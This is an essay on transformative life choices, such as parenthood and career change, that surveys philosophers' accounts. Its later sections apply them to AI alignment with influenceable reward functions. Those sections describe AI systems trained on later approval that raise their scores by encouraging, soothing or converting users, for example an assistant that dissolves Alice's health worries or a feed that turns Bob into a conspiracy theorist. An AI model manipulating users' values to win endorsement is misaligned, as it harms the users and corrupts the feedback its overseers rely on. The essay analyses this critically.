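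Pettigrew thinks Fernando should commit the money to charity. The formula alone doesn't support this, because a large enough weight on the retired Fernando would favour the portraits. Pettigrew also argues that Fernando can reasonably give more weight to his present self, to whom he is more closely connected. Burri replies with the case of Fernanda, who wants portraits now but knows she will prefer charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits, which seems wrong. As with the nobleman and his land, we seem to sympathise with the better cause rather than the earlier self.

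Pettigrew could add that morally better preferences deserve more weight. Burri accepts that his theory allows this, but she thinks the guidance then comes from the moral judgment. Once Fernanda has decided on other grounds that charity matters more, she can find weights to match. The formula can then serve as a check, since something may have gone wrong if no weights would justify her decision. Burri still recommends the book, partly because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

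The philosopher Arif Ahmed has raised a different objection to giving closer selves more weight: it can leave a person open to exploitation. Suppose Fernando's scheme let him change his mind for a fee. He might pay £100 to join at 30 and another £100 to leave at 65, ending up with his original pension and £200 poorer. Pettigrew replies that being exploitable doesn't make someone irrational. That seems right here, because if two governments with different aims take turns in office, one may pay to start a project and the other may pay to stop it without either making a mistake.

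#### Does the method settle anything?

The method settles some cases. If the mother's ratings are 4.5 and 1.5, the woman should stay childless, however she weights her selves. If the mother would rate her life 15, having a child would score 4 + 11w, which is the higher score whenever the mother's weight, w, is above 0.2. The woman could still choose a lower weight, but she would have to justify giving so little weight to someone who will live with the result for 50 years.

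On the original figures, the duties Pettigrew describes don't determine the choice between 0.4 and 0.6. In a short summary of the book, he admits that they leave "a lot of wiggle room" and says it can be rational to adopt a child you don't currently want because of the weight you give to your future selves. It can also be rational not to. The woman asked which choice to make, and she has learned only that it depends on how far she is willing to identify with the mother she would become.

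### Nudges that change what people value

Pettigrew also uses the method to repair Thaler and Sunstein's "as judged by themselves" test, which a nudge can pass by producing the approval that appears to justify it. Pettigrew uses two cases to show why the original test fails, and why asking whether the person would approve both before and after the nudge doesn't fix it. In both cases, a man is deciding whether to adopt a child, and his ratings will stay the same if he doesn't.

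| | Rating of child-free life | Rating of life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent always prefers adopting, so he would approve of a nudge towards it whenever anyone asked him. But the nudge would take him from a life he rates at 120 to one he rates at 12.

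Pettigrew's test is that a nudge is legitimate only if the person's global utilities favour it both before and after. Suppose the man gives three quarters of the weight to his present self and a quarter to his later self. Adopting then scores

0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99,

against 120 for staying child-free, so the nudge fails, which seems to be the right result.

The happy parent is more troubling. With the same weights, adopting scores 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38, against 12 for staying child-free. If he gives more weight to his new self than to his old one after adopting, the nudge passes at both times. Yet Pettigrew introduced the happy parent as someone it seems wrong to nudge, because the government would be steering him towards an end he doesn't have and giving him that end in the process. The nudge passes the new test because the man's future enthusiasm is so great that adopting scores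 higher with any weight above one thirtieth on his later self.

Pettigrew would answer that the weights have to be the man's own. If the man says he doesn't recognise himself in the parent he would become, that is evidence he gives that parent very little weight, and the nudge may then be illegitimate. But he has a duty to give his later self some weight, and one thirtieth isn't much. This requirement protects people least when the nudge would make them most enthusiastic about having been nudged.

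Many people have never thought about such weights. Pettigrew thinks a government may nudge them only if it has strong evidence that the weights they would set, if they considered the matter, would favour the nudge. Otherwise it would be choosing their ends for them, which he compares to party propaganda in schools. He objects to a government having this kind of power, or perhaps anyone else with great power over people's lives. He doesn't base the objection on autonomy, because on one well-known account a person is autonomous if she endorses her ends on reflection, and the happy parent would do that after the nudge.

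### If an AI system did the calculation

Suppose the woman gives an AI system her current ratings and it estimates her later ones from other people's accounts. It still needs the weights. Its developer could supply a default, but a default of 0.4 would lead the system to advise everyone with her ratings to stay childless, and a default of 0.6 would lead it to advise them all to have a child. A developer with millions of users would be choosing the weights for many of them without their knowing that there was a choice.

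The system could try to infer her weights. Pettigrew suggests that a government could do this from people's past choices and what they say about their future selves. But her pension contributions may show only how much she cares about having money at 75, when she expects to want much the same things as now. They are weak evidence of how much weight she would give a self with different values. Figures from other people would show which weights are common, but she may have good reasons to use unusual ones.

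It seems better to ask the woman herself, since she is available. Pettigrew's view about disagreements over rationality supports this. If someone heavily discounts his retired self because he has been misinformed about the arguments, an adviser can correct him. If he knows the arguments and still disagrees with the adviser, Pettigrew thinks a nudger should respect his view. An AI system could likewise tell the woman what Pettigrew and his critics say about duties to later selves, and then use the weights she gives.

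This returns some authority to her earlier self. She can't follow her present preference alone, because she has to give the mother some weight. But within the range her duties allow, she decides by her present view of the weights, though a mother of 40 might set them differently.

We could average the weights the two selves propose. If the woman proposes 0.3 and the mother would propose 0.8, the midpoint is 0.55, which favours having a child. But the midpoint gives the two proposals equal weight, and we would need a reason for that too. Pettigrew stops the regress by comparing the woman to someone who chooses for other people. Such a person must consider what the others want, but not what weights they would use if they were choosing.

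Pettigrew also says that the present self will step down and give the next self the power to decide. That makes the arrangement seem fairer, but it helps only if the next self can revise the decision, as the lawyer could but a mother couldn't.

It would not help to wait and see whether the woman later approves of the weight she chose, because she would probably approve whichever weight it was. If she chooses 0.4, she will stay childless and probably think at 40 that she was right not to give more weight to a mother she never became. If she chooses 0.6, she will have a child and probably be glad she gave the mother so much weight.

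## Can such a choice be justified without either self's verdict?

Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, tells of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they had theirs. He eventually had a child and became boring too, but he was happy. He seems to have approved of having a parent's preferences, though he had preferred not to have them before. On whether he chose rightly, Ullmann-Margalit asks, "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

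Perhaps we should stop trying to decide which self should judge the choice. We could accept that reasons don't settle it, look for a justification in how the person makes it, or compare the two lives directly, whatever either self thinks of them.

### Decisions too big for ordinary reasons

In *Opting*, an earlier version of the essay, Ullmann-Margalit compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Taking a sweet from a bowl of identical ones is a very small decision. You have no reason to prefer any of them, so you just pick one. At the other extreme is what she calls *opting*. You opt when you knowingly make a decision that will transform your beliefs and desires and that you can't take back. You also keep thinking about the option you rejected, and may judge your life partly by comparing it with the one you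 didn't lead. One of her examples is Edward VIII, who gave up the throne for the woman he loved.

On the usual account, a rational choice is the one that best satisfies your desires, given what you believe. This account covers some changes of mind. If you learn that a course costs twice as much as you thought, you can work out how your other beliefs should change to fit. But Ullmann-Margalit thinks opting is more like suddenly seeing a drawing of a vase as two faces. The woman of 32 would notice different things as a mother and treat different things as evidence, and she can't calculate the result in advance. The best anyone in her position could do is choose well by her present beliefs and desires, but this doesn't make her choice the best one by the standards she will have afterwards. Ullmann-Margalit concludes that the ordinary notion of rational choice doesn't extend to opting.

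She doesn't conclude that people who opt are irrational, because they would be irrational only if there were a rational way to opt and they failed to use it. A choice can also be reasonable without being the best possible one.

The 2006 essay also argues that all reasons come from within some framework of values, so we can't use reasons to justify choosing the framework itself, just as nobody can justify deductive logic without using deduction. Ben-Menahem (2020) quotes this argument in *Changing one's mind* and replies that people's values aren't organised like a system of logic, with axioms that everything else depends on. People who lose faith in communism, or in life on a kibbutz, usually begin by noticing that it has led to something they dislike, and only then question its foundations. The woman might likewise notice that the independence she prizes has left her lonely, and so have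 a reason of her own to value it less.

This seems right, but it doesn't answer the first argument. The woman could examine her values carefully and still not know what she would care about as a mother. But the first argument leaves room for reasons that both later selves would accept. She will probably want to be healthy, solvent and on good terms with her partner whichever life she leads. These reasons can rule out some options, such as having a child with a violent man, even if they don't help her choose between the rest.

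#### Converting and drifting

People can also go through a transformation without opting. In *converting*, someone knows her life is about to change but feels she has no real choice, and she comes to see her old life as wrong. For example, a lawyer might watch nurses look after his dying father and feel from then on that he has to become a nurse. In *drifting*, someone makes a series of decisions without realising that together they amount to a big one. The woman could drift into childlessness by deciding each year to wait another.

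Ullmann-Margalit speculates that people find opting so difficult that they sometimes disguise it. They may pretend to themselves that a decision is small, or arrange their thoughts so that one option seems inevitable.

She does think a person can honestly make some big decisions smaller by dividing them into reversible steps. A couple can live together before they marry. A professor offered a post in an unfamiliar country can teach there for a term, then bring her family for a year, and then decide. The lawyer could work weekends as a care assistant before he gives up his practice.

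This is good advice where it's possible, but nobody can have a child for a trial period. The trial may also partly transform the person. After a year of weekends on a ward, the lawyer will know more about nursing, but he may also have begun to care about what nurses care about. If he then decides to retrain, his decision already reflects some of his later self's values. It would differ from drifting mainly because he knew from the start where the steps might lead.

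### Choosing in order to find out

Although the woman can't know what being a parent would be like for her, Paul thinks she can know whether she wants to find out, and can choose rationally on that basis. Paul calls this choosing for the sake of *revelation*. As quoted in McQueen's *Choosing to be changed*, Paul says that to choose the experience rationally, you must prefer to discover "whether and how your preferences will change", and to decline it rationally, you must prefer not to discover this.

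In the expected value formula, the woman puts a value on the discovery itself and leaves out the missing value of parenthood. She can rationally have a child if she is curious about who she would become, even if parenthood turns out to be miserable, or stay as she is if she would rather not know. She relies on a preference she has now, but because it is about discovery rather than children, she doesn't have to decide whether the mother or the childless woman is right.

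Revelation is less helpful when both options would be transformative. If the lawyer were choosing between nursing and a monastery, he would discover a new self either way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Agnes Callard points out that revelation pursued for its own sake gives no way to value one discovery over another. Becoming addicted to heroin would also reveal something new, but almost everyone would refuse because they expect the discovery to be bad. This suggests that we never cared about discovery alone.

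McQueen has a moral objection to choosing for the sake of revelation. If a child asks his mother why she had him, "to find out what it would be like" isn't a good enough answer. He could reasonably expect her to mention that she wanted someone to love, or thought she could look after him well. The same answer would be a poor one to give a husband who asks why you married him. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that Paul could call this an objection to any choice based on self-interest, not to revelation in particular. That may be true, but the mother's answer would still be inadequate.

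#### Acting from who one is now

McQueen proposes that people should often decide by their practical identity, meaning the values, commitments and social roles they endorse. For example, Julia, a doctor in a small English town, is considering volunteering at a hospital in a war zone in Syria. She can't know what the work would be like or how it would change her, but she values being a doctor and helping people in need, and that gives her a good reason to go. Similarly, someone who misses a football match to comfort a bereaved friend does so because he cares about being a good friend, without first imagining how each evening would feel.

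In the case of parenthood, this gives the woman reasons to have a child if she values family life and caring for people, and reasons not to if she values solitude, travel and her work. Having a child could change all of these values, but McQueen asks why that should matter to her now, if she can't predict the change and wants to act with integrity. An act can express what someone cares about whatever happens to her afterwards.

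This works well for Julia, whose values all favour going. But it gives the decision back to the earlier self, and Parfit's nobleman could defend his document in the same way. It is also less useful to someone whose values conflict. The woman of 32 rates a childless life above having a child by only 6 to 4, so she presumably has reasons on both sides. McQueen allows revelation to break the tie when someone's values support both options well. So revelation could legitimately decide her choice if she is torn, though it would be a bad reason for someone with no other interest in being a parent.

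McQueen also finds a limited use for the philosopher Marcus Arvan's view that the rational response to Paul's problem is to become resilient enough to cope with whatever happens. A woman who already wants to care for a child is more likely to do it well if she can cope with exhaustion, but nobody should have a child in order to become more resilient.

### Working towards values one doesn't yet have

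Callard thinks the sharp break in Paul's examples is partly an illusion. People who become parents have often thought and learned about parenthood for years. The moment when a couple decides to go ahead is, in her words, "embedded in a longer transformative journey".

Callard calls this kind of journey *aspiration*. Someone who wants to appreciate wine doesn't know at first what to notice when she takes a sip. She can't be drinking it for the pleasure a connoisseur gets, because she doesn't get it yet. But she has a vague idea that there is something worth appreciating, and she tries to grasp it better. Callard calls her reasons *proleptic*, meaning they are provisional and aimed at a good she only partly understands. Part of her reason for drinking is, in effect, the value that the person she is trying to become would see in wine.

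The lawyer could aspire to be a nurse in this way. He might begin with little more than a feeling that nurses understand something about illness that he doesn't. He might then read their memoirs, volunteer at a hospice and learn to sit quietly with someone who is frightened. Each step would give him a slightly better idea of what he is aiming at, so he would never have to make an unexplained leap from a lawyer's values to a nurse's.

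Paul could answer Callard much as she answered Harman. If the preparation teaches a woman what having a child is like, she has already been transformed before she gives birth. If it doesn't, she still has the child without knowing what it will be like. A person learning about wine can try another glass and change her mind, but nobody can sample the attachment to her own child before deciding whether to have one.

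Callard could accept the first half of this. If the transformation happened gradually and the woman had some reason for each step, the whole process may have been rational even though no single decision was transformative. The second half is more serious, because the lawyer at his hospice can see the work he aspires to do, while the woman may be preparing for something that her preparation doesn't resemble.

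A person must also choose what to aspire to. The woman could spend the next few years trying to become a good mother or a serious painter, and either way she would be working towards a good she doesn't fully grasp. If she leans against having a child, she isn't yet aspiring to motherhood and needs a reason to start. People can also aspire to things that aren't worth having. A young man training himself to enjoy life in a violent gang may feel that he will understand its value later. His reasons are proleptic in form, but what he expects to appreciate isn't good. To tell his case from the lawyer's, we need some view about which values are worth acquiring.

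### Making a reason by committing

The philosopher Ruth Chang begins her paper *Transformative Choices* with an adapted joke. An angel offers the head of a philosophy department wisdom, truth or ten million dollars. The head chooses wisdom and is transformed, but then sits staring at the table. When a colleague asks her to say something, she replies, "I should have taken the money."

The professor's values changed because of what she received. Chang (2015) is more interested in cases where making the choice itself changes the person. These cases arise when the reasons for and against each option don't make either one better, but the options aren't exactly equal either. Chang calls such options "on a par". The test with a £500 bonus suggested that parenthood and childlessness might be on a par for the woman.

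Chang argues that a person can put her will behind a reason she already has and so make it count for more. Suppose the lawyer has compared his two careers thoroughly. Nursing would let him see the people he helps, the law gives him difficult problems to solve, and neither career is better overall. If he commits to caring for patients, he has more reason to become a nurse, and he has become someone for whom nursing is the rational choice. On Chang's account, the commitment itself changes him, whether or not the work later does, so this would be true even if the nursing school closed before his first class.

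Chang's account explains why people facing a hard choice usually feel that they are deciding what kind of person to be, rather than picking a sweet from a bowl, even when they think neither option is better. Other accounts leave this out. Chang's limit on the power of commitment is also sensible. The 14-year-old girl in Harman's example can't justify conceiving a child by committing herself to it, because her reasons to wait haven't run out.

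Many philosophers doubt that willing something can give you a reason to do it. Even if it can, the woman could equally well have committed herself to painting, and she would then have had more reason not to have a child. Either choice would supply its own justification, much as a self-confirming choice produces her later approval. Chang can reply that nothing else was available to guide her. That is fair if her reasons really had run out, but people can easily mistake tiredness for having run out of reasons. A woman who commits herself after one weekend of thinking may have missed the consideration that would have decided the matter.

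It's also unclear how long the new reason lasts. Suppose that at 40, as a mother, she no longer stands behind her commitment. If the reason disappears when she withdraws her will, the justification for her choice depends on her later self. If it remains, she has to accept that her choice was justified by an act of will that now means nothing to her, even if she regrets having a child. The second answer seems better because what happens at 40 can't change whether she had a good reason at 32, but it makes the commitment a matter for her earlier self alone.

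### Comparing what the two lives contain

In *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*, Jennifer Hawkins (2019) argues that the best choice for someone's own good is the one that leads to the future with the most welfare. What is good for her in that future depends on what she and the world are like then, not on what she wants now or wanted in the past, so the justification doesn't have to come from her attitudes before the change. Several theories of welfare can fit this framework. One counts only pleasure and pain, while *objective list* theories count goods such as friendship, achievement and knowledge.

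Hawkins's main example is Sharon, a gifted painter with recurrent depression. The illness stops her working and damages her relationships, but she has come to see it as something she must put up with to have her talent, and is even a little proud of it. A medication would end the depression, but it would also change her personality. She would give up painting, find other work that suited her just as well, and have lasting relationships for the first time. Sharon doesn't want this, and she thinks people who live like that are shallow. Hawkins still judges that taking the medication would be good for her, and many readers will agree.

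But the same framework seems to recommend too much. A scientist offers Chloe a "magnificent alteration" that would erase her memories and values and give her the personality most likely to lead to a good life. Her present life is going fairly well, but the new one would be much better. Chloe is appalled, and Hawkins shares the intuition that she has little or no reason to accept.

Hawkins argues that the person who woke up would still be Chloe, using a thought experiment by Bernard Williams in which a captor is going to erase your mind, give you false memories and then torture you. It would make sense to fear the torture, which suggests that you would still be there to feel it. Chloe would have a new character, but that doesn't do much to distinguish her case from Sharon's, because Sharon might have one too.

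Hawkins suggests looking instead at what a person loses during the transition. Someone who changes radically loses her old friends and projects before she has new ones, which take years to build. To illustrate with invented figures for the lawyer, suppose each year as a lawyer is worth 5, each of three years of training is worth 1, and each year as a nurse is worth 7.

| Working years left | Stay in law | Retrain as a nurse |
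|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 × 5 = 125 | 3 × 1 + 22 × 7 = **157** |
| 8 | 8 × 5 = **40** | 3 × 1 + 5 × 7 = 38 |

He should retrain if he is 40 and stay if he is 57, although nursing suits him equally well at both ages. The losses from a change also depend on the theory of welfare. If only pleasure counts, Chloe could recover quickly by finding simple pleasures. If deep friendships and absorbing work count for more, she would have much more to rebuild. Hawkins admits that this doesn't solve the problem entirely, because she should still accept under the framework if her new life would be good enough to make up for the losses.

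#### Breaking a tie and overruling both selves

This approach can help when both later selves would approve. The Turnaway Study compared women who had abortions with women whom clinics refused. The two groups' later verdicts didn't favour either outcome, but the refusals harmed women's finances and physical health. Someone who counts health as a good therefore has a reason to prefer having the abortion, and that reason doesn't depend on which group we ask. It isn't conclusive, because the comparison leaves out other goods, such as the relationship with the child.

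The tie is easiest to break when one life is better in some respect and no worse in any other. For example, if pregnancy would seriously endanger the woman's health and she could have equally close relationships without a child, she doesn't need to weigh anything. More often, one life contains more of one good and less of another. As a mother she might have a closer relationship than any she has now but finish half as many paintings. An objective list includes both goods, but ranking the two lives also requires weights, and people who agree about the list can disagree about the weights.

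Using the list against both selves is much more controversial. Sharon's case is not an example of this, because Hawkins stipulates that Sharon will be glad she took the medication. Suppose instead that Sharon has good friends and succeeds at her new work, but finds the life unrewarding and spends the next 40 years wishing she were still a depressed painter. It's no longer obvious that the change was good for her. Since the goods are the same in both versions, this suggests that her later appreciation was part of why the change seemed good for her in the original.

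A defender of objective lists could reply that we already overrule people who have adapted to deprivation. If a woman has never had enough to eat and says she doesn't mind, most of us still think more food would be good for her. But nearly everyone agrees about food, and agreement becomes rarer as the list gets longer. An adviser who believed that every full life includes children could tell a contented childless woman, whatever she said at any age, that she had chosen badly. Barnes's criticism of those who discount what disabled people tell them would apply to this adviser too.

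### What is left for an adviser to do

Suppose the woman asks her adviser to tell her what to do. If he has a sound theory of welfare, he can compare the two lives for her, since she doesn't have to take part in a comparison of health or income. The other accounts require her to discover who she would become or to make a commitment, and he can't do either for her.

The adviser can still be useful. If she is putting off a decision about parenthood, he can point out that waiting another year is a bigger decision at 38 than at 32. He can suggest reversible steps, such as looking after her sister's children for a fortnight. If she says she is curious about parenthood, he can ask what she would tell the child. Just as a teacher can help an aspiring wine drinker by telling her what to look for, the adviser could introduce the lawyer to nurses who can explain what they value in their work.

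On Chang's account, he should help the woman look for reasons as long as she may have missed one, and stop once the reasons have run out. Telling her then that he would have the child gives her no new evidence about which life is better. She might follow him out of relief and never commit herself to either life.

He could also tell her to toss a coin, an idea from a Piet Hein poem included in Ullmann-Margalit's 2006 essay. While the coin is in the air, she may notice which side she is hoping for. Like the people in Levitt's experiment, she is free to ignore how it lands. She may learn that she is less undecided than she thought, though the toss won't show her what she would hope for as a mother.

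## What if the AI system helps to make the person who judges its answer?

An AI system that answers the lawyer's question about retraining may also help to shape the person who later judges that answer. A friend who tells him to toss a coin can leave the rest to him, but the system may stay involved for years. It could help him through the nursing course and talk to him on the evenings when he wishes he had stayed in the law.

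Suppose 100 lawyers ask whether to retrain, and the system tells them to do it and says no more. A year later, 70 of them endorse the answer. Another 100 similar lawyers get the same answer followed by months of encouragement, and 95 endorse it. The encouraged group got the better service by the standard of later endorsement, because that standard counts endorsements regardless of what caused them.

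Some of the extra 25 approvals may be well earned. Suppose that for 10 of these lawyers, the encouragement came with practical help, such as finding a hospital placement nearer home, and their year went better as a result. The other 15 had as bad a year as they would have had anyway, but whenever one complained, the system told him he was born to be a nurse, until he believed it. The standard of later endorsement counts all 25 approvals equally, although an adviser who cared about these people would be pleased about the 10 and worried about the 15.

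Encouraging people afterwards can also change which answer is best by the standard. Suppose 80 of the lawyers would have endorsed being told to stay in the law if the system had said nothing more. Lawyers who stay are hard to cheer up, so months of encouragement would raise the figure only to 85. The system then gets the most approval by sending everyone to nursing school and encouraging them afterwards, even though, without any encouragement, more of them would have approved of staying than of nursing.

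This can happen without anyone intending it. Developers often train AI systems by having them try many responses and strengthening the ones that score well. If the score is approval after a year, encouragement scores 95 and silence scores 70, so training strengthens encouragement. A career coach who wants good reviews has a similar incentive to encourage people, but has far fewer clients to practise on than an AI system does.

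### Putting the person's values inside the model

Engineers usually describe this kind of training with a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions the system can take, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a *reward function* that scores each step. Training looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. The process has one fixed reward function, which is fine for Fred, who wants the diamond throughout.

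Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the scoring change too. Their model has five parts:

- **S** is the set of states of the world, such as which job the lawyer has.
- **Θ** is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. Each one, written θ, includes anything that affects how he evaluates things, such as his preferences, beliefs and emotions.
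- **A** is the set of actions the system can take, such as encouraging him or saying nothing.
- **T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)** is the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and what the system does.
- **R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)** is the score that a person in cognitive state θ would give to a step.

The important part is T, which makes the lawyer's next cognitive state depend on the system's present action. The system can therefore raise its score either by improving his life or by changing how he scores it. The model also lets him score any step from any cognitive state, including steps that happen when he is in a different one. We need this to represent someone who dislikes the thought of being happily manipulated.

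Because θ includes beliefs and emotions, the model treats a lawyer who learns the true odds of getting a place the same as one who loses interest in nursing. Carroll and colleagues would like to separate the two cases, but doubt that anyone can do so reliably when learning a person's preferences from behaviour and feedback.

Their opening example is Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. So far this is much like the case of the nobleman and his document, and the assistant has to decide whether to follow Alice's earlier request or her later one.

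Suppose that developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that people end up more satisfied if it soothes their worries about health than if it keeps urging them to eat well. It therefore soothes Alice, who goes on eating badly but no longer feels guilty. She is truly satisfied and later endorses what the assistant did, but the Alice who made the original request would be horrified. In terms of the model, the assistant changed θ, which includes her worry, because that was easier than changing s, which includes her diet.

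### Which self should score the steps?

Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every θ the person could reach. A developer then has to decide whose scores count. In their simplest example, the system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone at each step. One step of exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to normal if it stops. The original Bob gives a step 10 if the system leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him the theories. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to being shown the theories.

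Over three steps, the totals are:

| Who does the scoring | Leave Bob alone | Show him the theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at the start | **30** | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | **100** |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | **300** |

The last row is later endorsement. It favours converting Bob even if there is only one step, since he would afterwards give the conversion 100 and being left alone 10. The middle row is like Bykvist's diagonal rule, because each self scores only the part of the life he lives. It favours conversion as long as there are at least three steps, enough for Bob's later enthusiasm to make up for the initial −100.

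Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment:

| Notion | Whose scores count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at each step scores that step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The self at the end scores everything | Rewards any influence that wins approval |
| Initial reward | The self at the start scores everything | Can lock in the starting values, or push someone into a life he will hate |
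| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have become without the system | Can't help him develop better than he would have alone, and can still reward bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self at each step, but the system must leave his development as it would have been | Often leads to inaction |
| Myopic reward | The present self, looking one step ahead | Less useful, and can still reward influence with quick results |
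| Privileged reward | One self that the developer considers correct | The developer has to choose the self |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become, each with a veto | Often leads to inaction |

Under initial reward, a system gains nothing by winning over a person's later self, because the later self's scores don't count. This works for Bob if he starts out normal. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers record his preferences, the system will keep him one, and will convert him again if he recovers.

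Scoring a system by preferences it didn't influence can also make it change people against their later wishes. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he isn't pursuing it and it wouldn't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him, but once he became a poet he would be averse to the life. Initial reward uses the preferences Derek starts with, so under it the system should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would score each step −10 while living it. Natural shifts reward uses the preferences he would have had without the system. It has the same result, because he would have kept his ambition.

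Privileged reward covers proposals like Yudkowsky's, in which an idealised version of the person gives the scores. The result may be fine if the developer chooses well, but this leaves the original problem of how to choose well.

The model can express a weighted average like Pettigrew's, though it isn't one of the eight. Suppose we give Bob's final self a weight of w and his initial self a weight of 1 − w. Showing him the theories then scores −300(1 − w) + 300w, which is more than 30 only if w is above 0.55. A lower weight may not protect him, though, because a system that can change Bob's values may also be able to change how strongly he holds them. With w at only 0.2, showing him the theories still scores more than 30 if the system can make him enthusiastic enough to score each step above 450. So a fixed weight on the later self gives less protection the better the system is at producing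 enthusiasm.

#### How far ahead the system looks

Recommender systems that learn from clicks come closest to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues compare the training of chatbots to final reward. In the standard method, people say which of a model's answers they prefer, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like those. People can prefer an answer because it is better, or because it influences them through flattery, a confident tone or omissions. Both comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions.

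If a developer waited a year before asking people to rate an answer, the ratings could reward the system for months of encouragement, which ratings given immediately after reading can't do. Waiting would seem more responsible because people would have had time to find out whether the advice was good, but it would also give the system a year to influence their ratings.

Carroll and colleagues study real-time reward in simplified cases where a person has two possible cognitive states and the system can move them from the original state to the other but not back. They prove that if the best long-run average score is higher after the change than without it, every optimal policy will change the person, provided the system plans far enough ahead. For example, if someone's present life can average at most 6 points a year and the changed life can average 7, the extra point each year will eventually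 outweigh any initial loss, however much the person objects at the start.

Looking only a short way ahead is also risky. Clickbait gets more clicks today but makes users lose trust in the recommendations, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Waiting a year before asking a person to judge an answer could similarly expose advice that sounds good but turns out badly. The delay helps when people will notice the effects of bad advice, but does harm when the system can stop them from minding those effects.

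#### The same numbers with a different story

It seems obvious that the system shouldn't convert Bob, but Diana's case has the same scores and the same effects of actions. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the sofa, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When she is tired, she scores being left alone 10 and being nudged −100. Once she has exercised and feels energised, she scores being left alone −100 and being nudged 100, and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

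Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana, though some would say it should respect her wish for peace. The scores in her case and Bob's are identical, so a general rule that uses only the scores can't support both nudging her and having the other system leave Bob alone.

You could object that the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different, and that a better description would include it. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on this omission, but doubt that developers could include everything relevant in practice. The missing facts here seem to be that the conspiracy theories are false and that exercise is good for Diana. Adding them would help, but the system would then rely on a standard of truth and a view about welfare rather than on approval alone.

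### Giving every self a veto

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It relies on a comparison with *inaction*, meaning a policy of never intervening. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every version of the person would score it at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every θ in Θ.

Here EU_θ is the expected total score according to θ. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it couldn't improve for any version of the person without making it worse for another. The system may influence the person, but only if no version of them that could result would object.

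Some advice to the lawyer would easily meet the standard. If he is going to retrain anyway, and the system finds him a cheaper course leading to the same qualification, he should be pleased with that advice both before and after he retrains.

The 32-year-old woman is harder to help. On the earlier figures, she now prefers not having a child by 6 to 4, but as a mother she would prefer having one by 9 to 3. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that she will have a child if the system says nothing. Her present self scores this at 5 and the mother scores it at 6. If the system's advice raises the chance to 60 per cent, the present self's score falls to 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8, so the present self vetoes the advice. If the advice lowers the chance to 40 per cent, the mother's score falls to 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.4, so the mother vetoes it. The system therefore can't say anything that changes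 the probability, even by accident.

A person's possible future selves can also veto an answer even if only the system could create them. Suppose Bob asks whether a rumour is true. The system could correct the rumour, but it could also turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist who would give the correction a low score. This possible Bob can block the correction, although he will never exist unless the system creates him. The more kinds of person a system could turn someone into, the less it is allowed to do for them, so a very persuasive system might not be allowed to do anything.

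Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction will often be the only policy that passes. They suggest that in such cases developers should consider whether to build the system at all. That seems reasonable to ask about a feed full of conspiracy theories, but an AI system that refused to discuss parenthood would also deprive the woman of facts she could use.

It also isn't clear what would count as inaction in her case. The system could refuse to answer, give her a list of considerations, or tell her to ask a friend, and each might lead to a different decision. If it says nothing, she may end up childless because she keeps putting the question off. Treating that outcome as neutral favors it without justification.

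The criterion can also be too permissive. In another of the paper's examples, which Carroll and colleagues concede is rather implausible, Charlie always drinks one unit of water a day less than he aims for. He aims for two and drinks one, so he scores his situation −1. The system can frighten him about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. Every possible Charlie thinks two units are better than one, so none of them vetoes the plan. But he now worries more and still misses his target, and he scores his new situation −5. The veto doesn't protect him because each possible Charlie compares amounts of water while holding his own level of worry fixed, and is never asked whether it would be better to worry less.

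### Limits on how far a system may change someone

In a paper for a 2026 workshop, Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that a criterion which usually recommends inaction is little use for systems that will influence people anyway. They would let a system try to improve a person's well-being, as far as it can estimate it, within five limits on how it may change her. One of these limits is *reflective endorsement*:

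J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

Here τ is the history of the person, the world and the system up to time T, and θ_T is her preferences at that time. D_refl measures her dissatisfaction when she looks back. It is high if she thinks a readily available change to the history would have been better. The system may follow a policy only if this dissatisfaction stays below a tolerance, ε_refl.

So the changed person does the judging, as in final reward. To try the formula on the 200 lawyers, we can give each a dissatisfaction score of 1 if he wishes he had stayed in the law and 0 otherwise, and require that the average not exceed 0.1. Taken alone, this limit would rule out the plain answer, which leaves 30 in 100 dissatisfied and so scores 0.3, but allow the same answer with months of encouragement, which scores 0.05.

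The choice of T also matters. If the developer asks for the verdict after a year, the system has an incentive to keep the lawyers' spirits up for that year but not afterwards. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the result depends on when the evaluation takes place. They mention averaging over a period as an alternative, but that would mostly give the system an incentive to keep encouraging the lawyers for longer.

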